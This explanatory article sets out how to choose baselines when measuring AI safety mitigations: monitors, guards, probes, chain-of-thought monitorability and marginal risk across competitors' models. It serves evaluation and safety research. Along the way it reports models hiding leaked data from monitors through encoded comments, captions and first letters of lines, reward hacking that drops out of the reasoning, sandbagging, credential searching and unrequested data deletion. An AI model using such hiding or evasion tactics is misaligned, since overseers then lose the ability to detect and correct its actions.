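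In tests of guards, "doing nothing" can mean never starting a task or stopping partway through, and the results can differ. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's price list to a new database. It has taken the old list offline and is about to publish the new one when a guard blocks it. The shop now has no price list and can't sell anything, whereas the old list would still be online if the agent had never started. The score of an agent that does nothing from the start is therefore the wrong reference point for a block partway through. The safe choice at that point may be to put the old list back, which the guard would have to let the agent do.

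## Monitors compared with no monitor, random review and cheaper monitors

A guard can block the shop's agent from putting the new price list online, but a monitor that flags the same step lets the list go online, and nothing changes until someone acts on the flag. Inside OpenAI, monitoring covers all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use and can page staff who are able to stop the work. How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly they respond and how quickly the agent works.

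Let d be the share of harmful acts that the monitor flags, t the share of those flags that someone reads in time, and s the share of those cases in which the person then stops the harm. The share of harm prevented is

d × t × s

If the monitor flags 90% of harmful acts, and reviewers reach half of the flagged acts in time (t = 50%) and stop 80% of those, then monitoring prevents 36% of the harm. If reviewers don't read the flags until the next morning, t is zero for a backup that the agent deleted at midnight, however good the monitor is. For a data theft that takes weeks, t could be close to 100%.

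### Detecting, preventing and deterring

Detection, prevention and deterrence are separate claims, and each needs its own comparator:

| Claim | Comparator | What to measure in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects harm | Random review of the same number of sessions, or a cheaper monitor | Share of the harmful sessions found |
| The monitor prevents harm | The same system, with nobody acting on the flags | Harm that occurred |
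| The monitor deters harm | The same system, with an agent that doesn't know about the monitor | Harm that the agent attempted |

Having no monitor is a poor baseline for detection. If nobody looks for harmful sessions, people learn of them only through complaints and accidents, so almost any monitor will seem like an improvement.

To test whether a monitor prevents harm, having no monitor is the right baseline in principle, but testers learn more if they run the monitor silently in the comparison arm. They can then see which harmful acts it flagged and what happened when nobody responded. Ignoring serious flags would be irresponsible with real users, so testers should run this experiment in a sandbox.

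Researchers sometimes use the attacks a monitor detects to estimate how many it would prevent. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads the internal activations of Reflection AI's model Beam and scores every token for signs of cyber misuse. They replayed attacks by Gray Swan and estimated that the probe would lower the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, a relative reduction of 93%. The estimate counts an attack as blocked if the probe flags it by the end of the response. This assumption is reasonable if the system holds back the answer until it is complete. If users see the text as the model writes it, a flag on the last line comes too late. A replay also ends at the first block, as do the saved conversations used to test filters.

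Monitoring can deter a model even if nobody ever reads a flag. Apollo Research published an example of reasoning in which a model considers running code against its instructions, reasons that its tool calls will be visible, and decides to obey. This one example shows that deterrence is possible, but not how common it is.

To measure deterrence, testers need two arms with the same monitor and should tell the agent about it in only one. Comparing an announced monitor with no monitor would mix the effects of deterrence and prevention. Testers also shouldn't count the monitor's own flags as the outcome, because the announcement may change what the agent writes as well as what it does.

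### A fixed number of reviews

Suppose a company has 100,000 agent sessions a week, of which 100 are harmful, and its staff can review 1,000. If they choose sessions at random, they will find one harmful session on average, and none in 37% of weeks. If a monitor ranks the sessions by suspicion and puts 60 of the harmful ones in the top 1,000, staff who review those will find 60, provided they recognise harm when they see it.

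The useful measure here is recall at a fixed budget. With N sessions and a budget of B reviews, it is

recall at B = harmful sessions among the B reviewed / all harmful sessions

Random review has an expected recall of B/N, so the gain over random review is the monitor's recall divided by B/N. In the example, the monitor's recall is 60%, random review's is 1%, and the gain is 60-fold.

The gain depends heavily on the budget. These are invented results for the same monitor:

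| Sessions reviewed | Found by random review | Found with the monitor | Recall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 20% | 200-fold |
| 1,000 | 1 | 60 | 60% | 60-fold |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 9-fold |

The gain over random review is largest in the row where the monitor misses 80 of the 100 harmful sessions. With 10,000 reviews, even a perfect monitor could do at most 10 times better than random review, because random review would already find a tenth of the harmful sessions. A developer who reports a gain over random review therefore has to report the number of reviews and the recall too.

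Calculating recall also requires knowing how many harmful sessions there are. Testers know this because they planted the 100 sessions, but a company has to estimate it for real traffic. Random review can help with that estimate, even though it finds so few harmful sessions, because it doesn't depend on which sessions the monitor flags.

Random review gives only a rough estimate of a monitor's recall when harm is rare. If staff review another 1,000 sessions at random and find one harmful one, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of harmful sessions is about 3 to 560. The monitor has already found 60, so its recall could be from 11% to 100%.

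### Cheaper monitors

Random review is easy to beat. If a keyword list would have put 45 of the harmful sessions among the top 1,000, the company's more expensive monitor finds 15 more than the list, compared with 59 more than random review. The money might also be better spent on additional reviews. Suppose the expensive monitor costs as much as 500 extra reviews, and the keyword list finds 62 harmful sessions with 1,500 reviews. The list is then the better choice, even though the expensive monitor finds more when both have 1,000 reviews. A fair comparison gives both options the same total budget, including the cost of running the monitor.

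The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs for Astra. Probes need less computing power. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe reduced the number of tokens the system produced per second by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though it also needed its own graphics processor. The first figure measures added computing power and the second measures lost speed on a different system, so they can't be used to calculate how much switching to a probe would save.

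Cheaper monitors aren't necessarily worse. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that read the text of the same sessions. They split each session into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. With the monitors calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe therefore missed about a quarter as many harmful chunks as Kimi K3 did.

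Matching the false alarm rates makes the comparison fairer, as with filters, but the labels may still favour the probe. Another language model labelled which chunks were harmful, and the probe was trained on more than a million chunks labelled this way. If the labelling model makes systematic mistakes, the probe can learn to repeat them and be scored as correct, while Kimi K3 is scored as wrong whenever it disagrees with the labels. Having human experts label a sample of the test chunks would show how much of the 20-point difference is due to labelling errors.

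The labelling procedure also left a chunk unlabelled when the answers to a series of policy questions didn't settle whether it was harmful. These chunks are probably the borderline cases, so both monitors may do worse in practice.

A false alarm rate of 5% may also be far too high for the staff available. In the company's 100,000 sessions, it could mean up to 4,995 false flags, about five times the 1,000 sessions the staff can review. If they reviewed 1,000 flagged sessions at random, they would find about 18 of the 93 harmful sessions flagged by the probe, or 14 of the 73 flagged by Kimi K3. These figures are only illustrative, because the detection rates are for chunks rather than sessions and the harmless sessions in the test were deliberately difficult. Reviewing the highest scores first should find more, but how many depends on how well the monitor ranks the most suspicious cases, which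 can't be determined from its recall at a 5% false alarm rate.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also reports that probes did better than larger prompted models at recognising harmful requests. But the prompted models hadn't been trained for that type of data, and the researchers hadn't put much effort into optimising the prompt. A better prompt can remove such an advantage, as the CourtGuard study showed for filters.

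Developers can also combine the two in a cascade, much like Anthropic's production filter. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests one in which a probe selects the conversations that a language model reads. Suppose the language model catches 95% of the harmful sessions it reads, but the company can afford to run it on only 5% of traffic:

| Monitor | Traffic the language model reads | Recall |
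|---|---|---|
| Language model on a random sample | 5% | 5% |
| Cascade, if the probe passes on 90% of harmful sessions | 5% | 86% |
| Language model on everything | 100% | 95% |

The cascade raises recall by 81 points over the random sample and lowers it by 9 points compared with running the language model on everything. A company that can't afford to run the language model on all its traffic should use the random sample as its baseline. A company that already runs it on everything should use the bottom row and decide whether the saving is worth the extra misses. The cascade's 86% recall is calculated on the assumption that the two stages miss sessions independently of each other.

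### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning may detect that a model is cheating on purpose when the model's actions alone look like an honest mistake. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that this works only if, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the written reasoning includes the incriminating part in a form that the monitor can read.

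The natural baseline for a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is one that sees the model's actions and final answers but not its reasoning. OpenAI makes this comparison with tests that its researchers Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what happened. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions, or both, and a separate grader supplies the correct answer.

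In some tests, researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the model's answer. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Still others use tasks with a measurable outcome, such as whether a coding model cheated to pass its tests.

OpenAI's score for a monitor is essentially the share of positive cases it recognises multiplied by the share of negative cases it recognises. A monitor that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25, so this measure avoids the flaw in R-Judge's main score.

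Monitors that read the reasoning, with or without the actions, did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same ordering for small models that run the same layers several times. In some examples, more passes led to shorter final answers that left out how a cue in the prompt had affected them, although the reasoning still explained it. An action-only monitor may therefore do badly because the model explains less in its answers.

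How much reading the reasoning helps depends on the type of harm. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would be obvious without it. Deliberate underperformance on a test is much harder to distinguish from inability. A developer who mainly worries about deleted databases could gain little from reading the reasoning, even if it helps a great deal on average.

OpenAI monitors both Astra's reasoning and its actions in actual use. Comparing such a system with an action-only monitor would show what access to the reasoning adds. A reasoning-only monitor's score is more useful for checking how informative the reasoning is by itself.

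Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning at most reasoning lengths, and generally harder to monitor from its reasoning and actions together, but easier to monitor from its actions alone. Reading the reasoning therefore adds less for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, both because the reasoning is less informative and because the action-only baseline is better.

The improvement in the baseline isn't always good news. In one test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures while doing other work. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments in a web page, while Sol used subtler methods, such as image captions or the first letters of lines. Astra was easier to catch because it hid the leak less skilfully, not because it was less willing to leak.

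The comparison between the models also depends on what the testers hold fixed. At the same medium effort setting, Astra writes much less reasoning than Sol, and its disadvantage is especially large. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, the gap largely closed in several tests, though not in all. This suggests that much of the gap comes from Astra writing less. Someone who runs both models at medium effort still needs the comparison at equal effort, because the monitor will be used under those conditions.

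The labels used to score a monitor also need checking. In a test of whether a model had obtained consent before acting, OpenAI found that most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Sometimes the two differed on which file operation needed confirmation. Sol's lower action-only score on that test at medium effort was mostly due to two misses.

### When the monitor is also the measuring instrument

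Developers also use monitors to measure whether other mitigations work. If a newly trained model gets fewer flags than the old one, either it misbehaves less or the monitor misses more of its misbehavior, and developers can't tell which from the number of flags.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol on internal coding work has this problem. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models produce a new one. A language model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

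Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be about 30% to 69% if the flags were independent. Both models did the same tasks, so the difference is not due to Astra having easier work.

But OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that monitors are substantially less able to detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning. OpenAI lists both the fewer flags and the reduced monitorability among its main findings about the model. Although both arms used the same tasks, the monitor's recall may have differed between them.

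Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags is the number of serious acts multiplied by the monitor's recall. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious acts, so that there were really 81 of them. What Astra's 34 flags mean then depends on the monitor's recall for Astra:

| Recall for Astra | Astra's serious acts | Change compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | −53% |
| 60% | 57 | −30% |
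| 42% | 81 | 0% |
| 30% | 113 | +40% |

OpenAI's monitorability tests don't show which row is right, because they use different tasks and a score that combines misses with false alarms. The monitor's recall on Astra would have to be less than half its recall on Sol to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely given Astra's better results in the simulated workplaces, where OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, so it still worked on Astra to some extent. Still, it's quite plausible that the true reduction is smaller than 53%.

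One of OpenAI's checks also depends on the models' written reasoning. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is weaker for a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

A better check would compare the state of each workspace before and after the task. Deleted files, changed permissions and uploaded data leave traces regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning. Testers could check for false claims about finished work by comparing the model's report with the record of the commands it ran.

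OpenAI could also run an action-only monitor on the same tasks. Its tests suggest that such a monitor works better on Astra than on Sol, so any bias would probably make Astra look worse. If Astra still had about half as many serious flags, the case for a real improvement would be much stronger.

Randomly reviewing unflagged tasks is less practical because serious acts are so rare. If reviewers checked 3,000 of Astra's unflagged tasks and found no serious acts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% of the unflagged tasks that could still contain one. That is 54 tasks, more than the monitor flagged. Lowering the limit to 10 tasks would take about 16,000 reviews, all finding nothing.

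Training can make the monitor less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During this small run, which wasn't part of any production model, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

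If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start of training correspond to the following:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 | +310% |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |

A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have recorded a 61% improvement, and one that recognised every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have recorded 10%. But judging by the solutions themselves, the problem seems to have got worse.

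The solutions are the independent measure here, because their features don't depend on whether the model's reasoning mentions hacking. Google also had a useful comparison, a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the other run. It doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the 26% rise in hacking, which could have come from the rest of the training.

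Testers can also measure a monitor's recall separately for each model by planting harmful sessions and counting how many the monitor flags. The sessions have to come from the model being tested, since a monitor that detects misconduct in Sol's reasoning may miss the same act in Astra's shorter reasoning. If testers instruct a model to misbehave, they have to remove that instruction from the record before giving it to the monitor. Even then, a model following an instruction may explain itself differently from one that broke a rule unprompted.

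Incidents discovered by other means are another independent measure. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release hadn't indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at those behaviours, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. Incident counts give only a minimum, because some incidents go unnoticed, and incidents come too late to inform the release decision. But a report from a user or an outside company can reveal a failure that the developer's own monitor missed.

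## Comparison with a world without the model and with other companies' models

A filter or monitor covers only the model it is attached to. A person blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model, an open-weight model with no filter, or a search engine. How much harm the filter prevents therefore depends on what people can do elsewhere, and testing one model with the filter on and off doesn't measure that.

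Risk assessments deal with this by estimating a model's marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. When they reviewed AI companies' safety policies, they found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

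### One filter, two baselines

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital networks. Ten of them succeed with pre-AI tools, but 50 succeed if they have help from a capable AI model. A company is about to release such a model and has a filter that blocks all of this help.

| What attackers can use instead | Break-ins if the new model is unfiltered | Break-ins if it is filtered | Prevented by the filter |
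|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI tools only | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| An equally capable model without a filter | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The filter looks essential in the top row and pointless in the bottom row. Likewise, the unfiltered model adds 40 break-ins a year to the pre-AI baseline but none to the post-AI baseline.

If the other model exists, the bottom row is the right one for a company deciding by itself whether to keep its filter. But the other company can reason in the same way. If neither model has a filter, adding one to either model alone would prevent no break-ins, but adding filters to both would prevent 40. The post-AI baseline also doesn't show that hospitals now suffer five times as many break-ins as before AI.

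Courts have dealt with similar cases. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

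### Estimating a world without AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline. For scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers first estimate each risk factor on the assumption that attackers get no significant benefit from AI. They then estimate how much risk AI adds when all the attackers make full use of it. This increase is the marginal risk of AI in general, so it can't be attributed to one company's model, let alone to that model's lack of a filter.

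The estimates depend heavily on historical data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build a baseline from past frequencies, incident reports and expert review. It notes that the baseline works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because that risk does not exist without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk mainly for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

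Studies of whether AI helps people make weapons typically compare it with internet searches, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That baseline is getting harder to set up, because search engines now use AI to answer questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead uses a baseline with a fixed date. One of its thresholds depends on whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, where "otherwise" can mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline doesn't move when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. But as time passes, estimating what people could have done with 2023 models takes more guesswork.

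### The case for counting other models

The absolute risk of a catastrophe is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data. Comparing two systems is often easier. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for AI systems that replace an existing process. An organisation can compare the new system with the old one even if nobody can establish the right answers.

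A post-AI baseline can also be accurate. If an equally capable model without a filter is available, a company's own filter may inconvenience its customers and prevent very little. The argument is strongest when the other model has open weights, because nobody can add a filter to copies people have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal if a new open model merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. It warns that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm will follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections.

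After researchers got past Fable 5's filter, Anthropic also used this type of baseline, arguing that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable. In its policy, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

### What the companies' frameworks allowed

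By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit themselves to mitigations for dangerous capabilities. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

| Company | Provision in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its mitigations if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
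| OpenAI | May adjust its mitigations if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if other public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the threat wouldn't occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
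| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

On a literal reading of Meta's wording, if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because the threat would still occur if only one of them had been released.

Anthropic's clause covered the case where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own protections, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate it.

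OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets more conditions. The company must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. The requirement to stay more protective would still allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the other developer's.

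### Three things to establish

To use such a clause properly, a company would have to show that the competitor's model has passed the capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent mitigations, and that lowering the company's own mitigations wouldn't meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably.

Developers struggle to judge what their own models can do. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still working out whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, Anthropic may have little evidence beyond published test results, which may come from different methods or overstate the model's capabilities.

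Mitigations are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and someone testing the model's answers may not be able to see a monitor that flags accounts for later review. Two companies may get equivalent protection from different techniques. If a company overestimates a competitor's capabilities or underestimates the competitor's mitigations, it may wrongly conclude that it can relax its own mitigations. Competitive pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

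Whether the total risk would stay the same depends on the type of harm. For misuse, it depends on how easily attackers can switch models. In the hospital example, suppose that a share w of the attackers would switch to the unfiltered model after being blocked, and that the rest would go back to pre-AI tools. The filter then prevents

(1 − w) × 40

break-ins a year. If three quarters switch, it prevents 10. Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may find it hard to run an open model on their own computers, so w could be well below 100% even when an equally capable model is free to download.

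Attackers can also use two models together. If 50 break-ins succeeded with the other model alone and 80 succeeded with both, the filter would prevent 30 even if every attacker already used the other model.

Accidents are different from misuse because the people harmed aren't trying to get around the mitigations. Suppose a competitor's model has 10 million users and gives dangerous medical advice to one in 100,000 of them, and so harms 100 people. If a company with 90 million users weakens its mitigations until its model gives such advice at the same rate, its model will harm another 900 people, even though a model that dangerous was already available.

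A second risky model can nearly double the chance that a model escapes human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

### Standards that slide

Using competitors' models as the baseline can lead to a bad result even when the comparison is accurate. The least careful developer sets the baseline for everyone, and one company's decision to drop a mitigation can prompt others to follow. Williams and colleagues also describe a slower "boiling frog" process, in which each company makes a change that adds little risk by itself and nobody adds up the changes. The same thing can happen across one developer's releases, but that developer at least has the records needed to notice it.

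*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls using existing models as a baseline for open-weight releases "a slippery slope" that could let risk grow exponentially. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release in the baseline, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

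A calculation in the discussion of *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how small each company's share of a risk can look. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first to build one has a 90% chance of having failed to align it. The chance of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.3%. With only two developers, it is 86.4%. Each of the three could therefore truthfully say that it adds less than 3 percentage points, and their contributions total less than 9 of the 89 points. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility of the developers agreeing to stop.

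### At least as safe as what exists

Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation, particularly for railways, uses a principle known by the French abbreviation GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like the companies' clauses, GAMAB doesn't require an estimate of how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms. But it makes the existing system a minimum standard for the new one, whereas the clauses let a company relax its safety measures because another company's system is worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

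The principle also fits railways better than AI. When a new signalling system replaces an old one, the old system's risk disappears, so total risk doesn't rise if the new system is at least as safe. A new AI model is usually used alongside existing models, so total risk can rise even if the new model is as safe as the safest of them. For example, adding a second model that might escape control raises the chance that at least one will.

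### Which provisions still stand

Anthropic dropped its clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version requires an analysis of the absolute risk that remains after mitigation. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and mitigations compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve.

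Competitors' mitigations still affect Anthropic's under the new policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started from strong future mitigations, which Anthropic could lower if others didn't match them. The new one starts from weaker mitigations, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do so or if it has a clear lead. With full information about competitors, the two rules might often lead to the same decision. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack that information, and the decision then depends on the starting point. The burden of proof is now on strengthening mitigations rather than on relaxing them.

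The change applies to future mitigations, and Anthropic kept its existing ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

OpenAI's clause dates from the April 2025 version of its framework. In that version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. Constantin (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, still linked to the April 2025 framework, so the clause was apparently still in force.

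In September 2025, Google DeepMind had already removed a broader provision that made its adoption of certain protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still marked the revised framework down for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment. It also scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify. Without such a limit, a company can keep finding that its next model adds little risk, and its framework doesn't define when the total risk has become too high.

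### Safety scores from different companies

Comparisons between companies' models can also go wrong when testers switch the mitigations off for one model and leave them on for another. In Anthropic's July results on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attackers had a success rate of 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, which had no added safeguards. Outsiders normally reach a competitor's model through a public endpoint, where its developer may run protections that testers can't see or switch off.

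Any such protections would have made Sol look more robust than it is by itself, so the true gap between the two models would be wider than the measured one. The mismatch would also put Claude at a disadvantage in a comparison of finished products, because many Claude users have additional protection against injections. This objection therefore doesn't undermine Claude's lead. If Sol had scored slightly better than Claude, hidden protections could have explained the whole difference.

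OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with several Claude models. According to the footnotes, Claude Fable's scores on two capability tests come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. The tests are ScreenSpot-Pro, which covers computer use, and ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. This substitution doesn't apply to the safety comparison.

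On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%. The 30.4% listed for Fable 5.1 was measured on Mythos, which is reasonable because OpenAI also ran Astra without its production safeguards. But both scores make the models' public versions look more useful to attackers than they are, and the public version of Astra refuses to write the kind of exploits ExploitGym tests. If the safeguards left on Mythos blocked any tasks, they lowered its score and exaggerated Astra's lead. OpenAI also lifted the six-hour time limit for its own models, which could only help them, though it reports that the effect was small.

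Refusals cause another mismatch. When OpenAI tested Fable 5.1 on professional medical questions, it had Claude Opus 5 answer those that Anthropic's safeguards refused. The combined score of 58.1% is higher than if refusals had counted as failures, but it reflects a mixture of two models. Opus 5 scored 56.4% by itself. If it is also weaker than Fable 5.1 on the refused questions, the combined score understates what Fable 5.1 could do without the safeguards.

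The safety comparison uses computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour. These are the rates of misaligned outcomes, with and without Auto-review, OpenAI's automatic check on an agent's actions:

| | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

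For the left column, OpenAI ran all the models in the same generic agent software and switched off its own additional protections. Astra's rate is 75% lower than Fable 5.1's. OpenAI acknowledges that the providers' safeguards and the computer tools still differed. If Anthropic's safeguards stopped some harmful actions, Claude's rates would be higher without them, and Astra's lead would be larger. The tools could have favoured either Astra or Claude. OpenAI designed the test and trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which probably favours Astra.

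Comparing one model's protected rate with another's unprotected rate can reverse their ranking. Sol's rate is more than twice Fable 5.1's when both are unprotected, but less than half of Fable 5.1's unprotected rate when Sol runs with Auto-review. A fair comparison of the products would need Fable 5.1's rate on the same tasks with Anthropic's auto mode on.

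## Which baselines model cards and papers report

Developers publish much of their evidence about mitigations in system cards, so outsiders can usually check only the comparisons in them. The table covers two cards from September 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. "Run again" means the developer tested the comparator on the current version of the test instead of reusing an old score.

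| Developer | Mitigation | Main comparator | Absolute rates | Run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusal training | Earlier Claude models | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Filters | Other Claude models, each with its own filters | Yes, mostly in charts | Yes, in the automated attack test |
| Anthropic | Agent guards | Same model, injection probes off | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Monitoring | Earlier Claude models facing the same monitor | Yes | Yes |
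| OpenAI | Refusal training | GPT-5.6 Sol; a helpful-only model in biology | Yes | Yes, usually in its latest version |
| OpenAI | Filters | None in the jailbreak tests, which run without filters | – | – |
| OpenAI | Agent guards | Same model, confirmation policy off | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Monitoring | GPT-5.6 Sol; a monitor that sees only actions | Yes | Yes |

The confirmation policy isn't strictly a guard, but OpenAI's announcement page for Astra gives rates with and without Auto-review, which is one.

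The prior version is the most common baseline, and Anthropic's earlier cards from 2026 also use it. In June, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. In July, it compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8.

Both companies now rerun older models when a test changes. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated hacking test, added seven, upgraded a grader and then reran the test on three older models. Scores for other companies' models are less reliable as baselines, because Anthropic generally takes them from those companies' publications or public leaderboards.

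Testing every model on the same tasks makes a comparison fair, but it can hide problems that appear only on newer tasks. Anthropic used a classifier to look for training episodes in which a model searched for or used credentials it shouldn't have. The classifier flagged none of the new model's episodes on tasks that had been in use since the oldest model in the comparison, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across all of the new model's training tasks, including newer ones. The rate on the older tasks is the right one for comparing models, though the 0.43% rate is a better guide to how the new model behaves.

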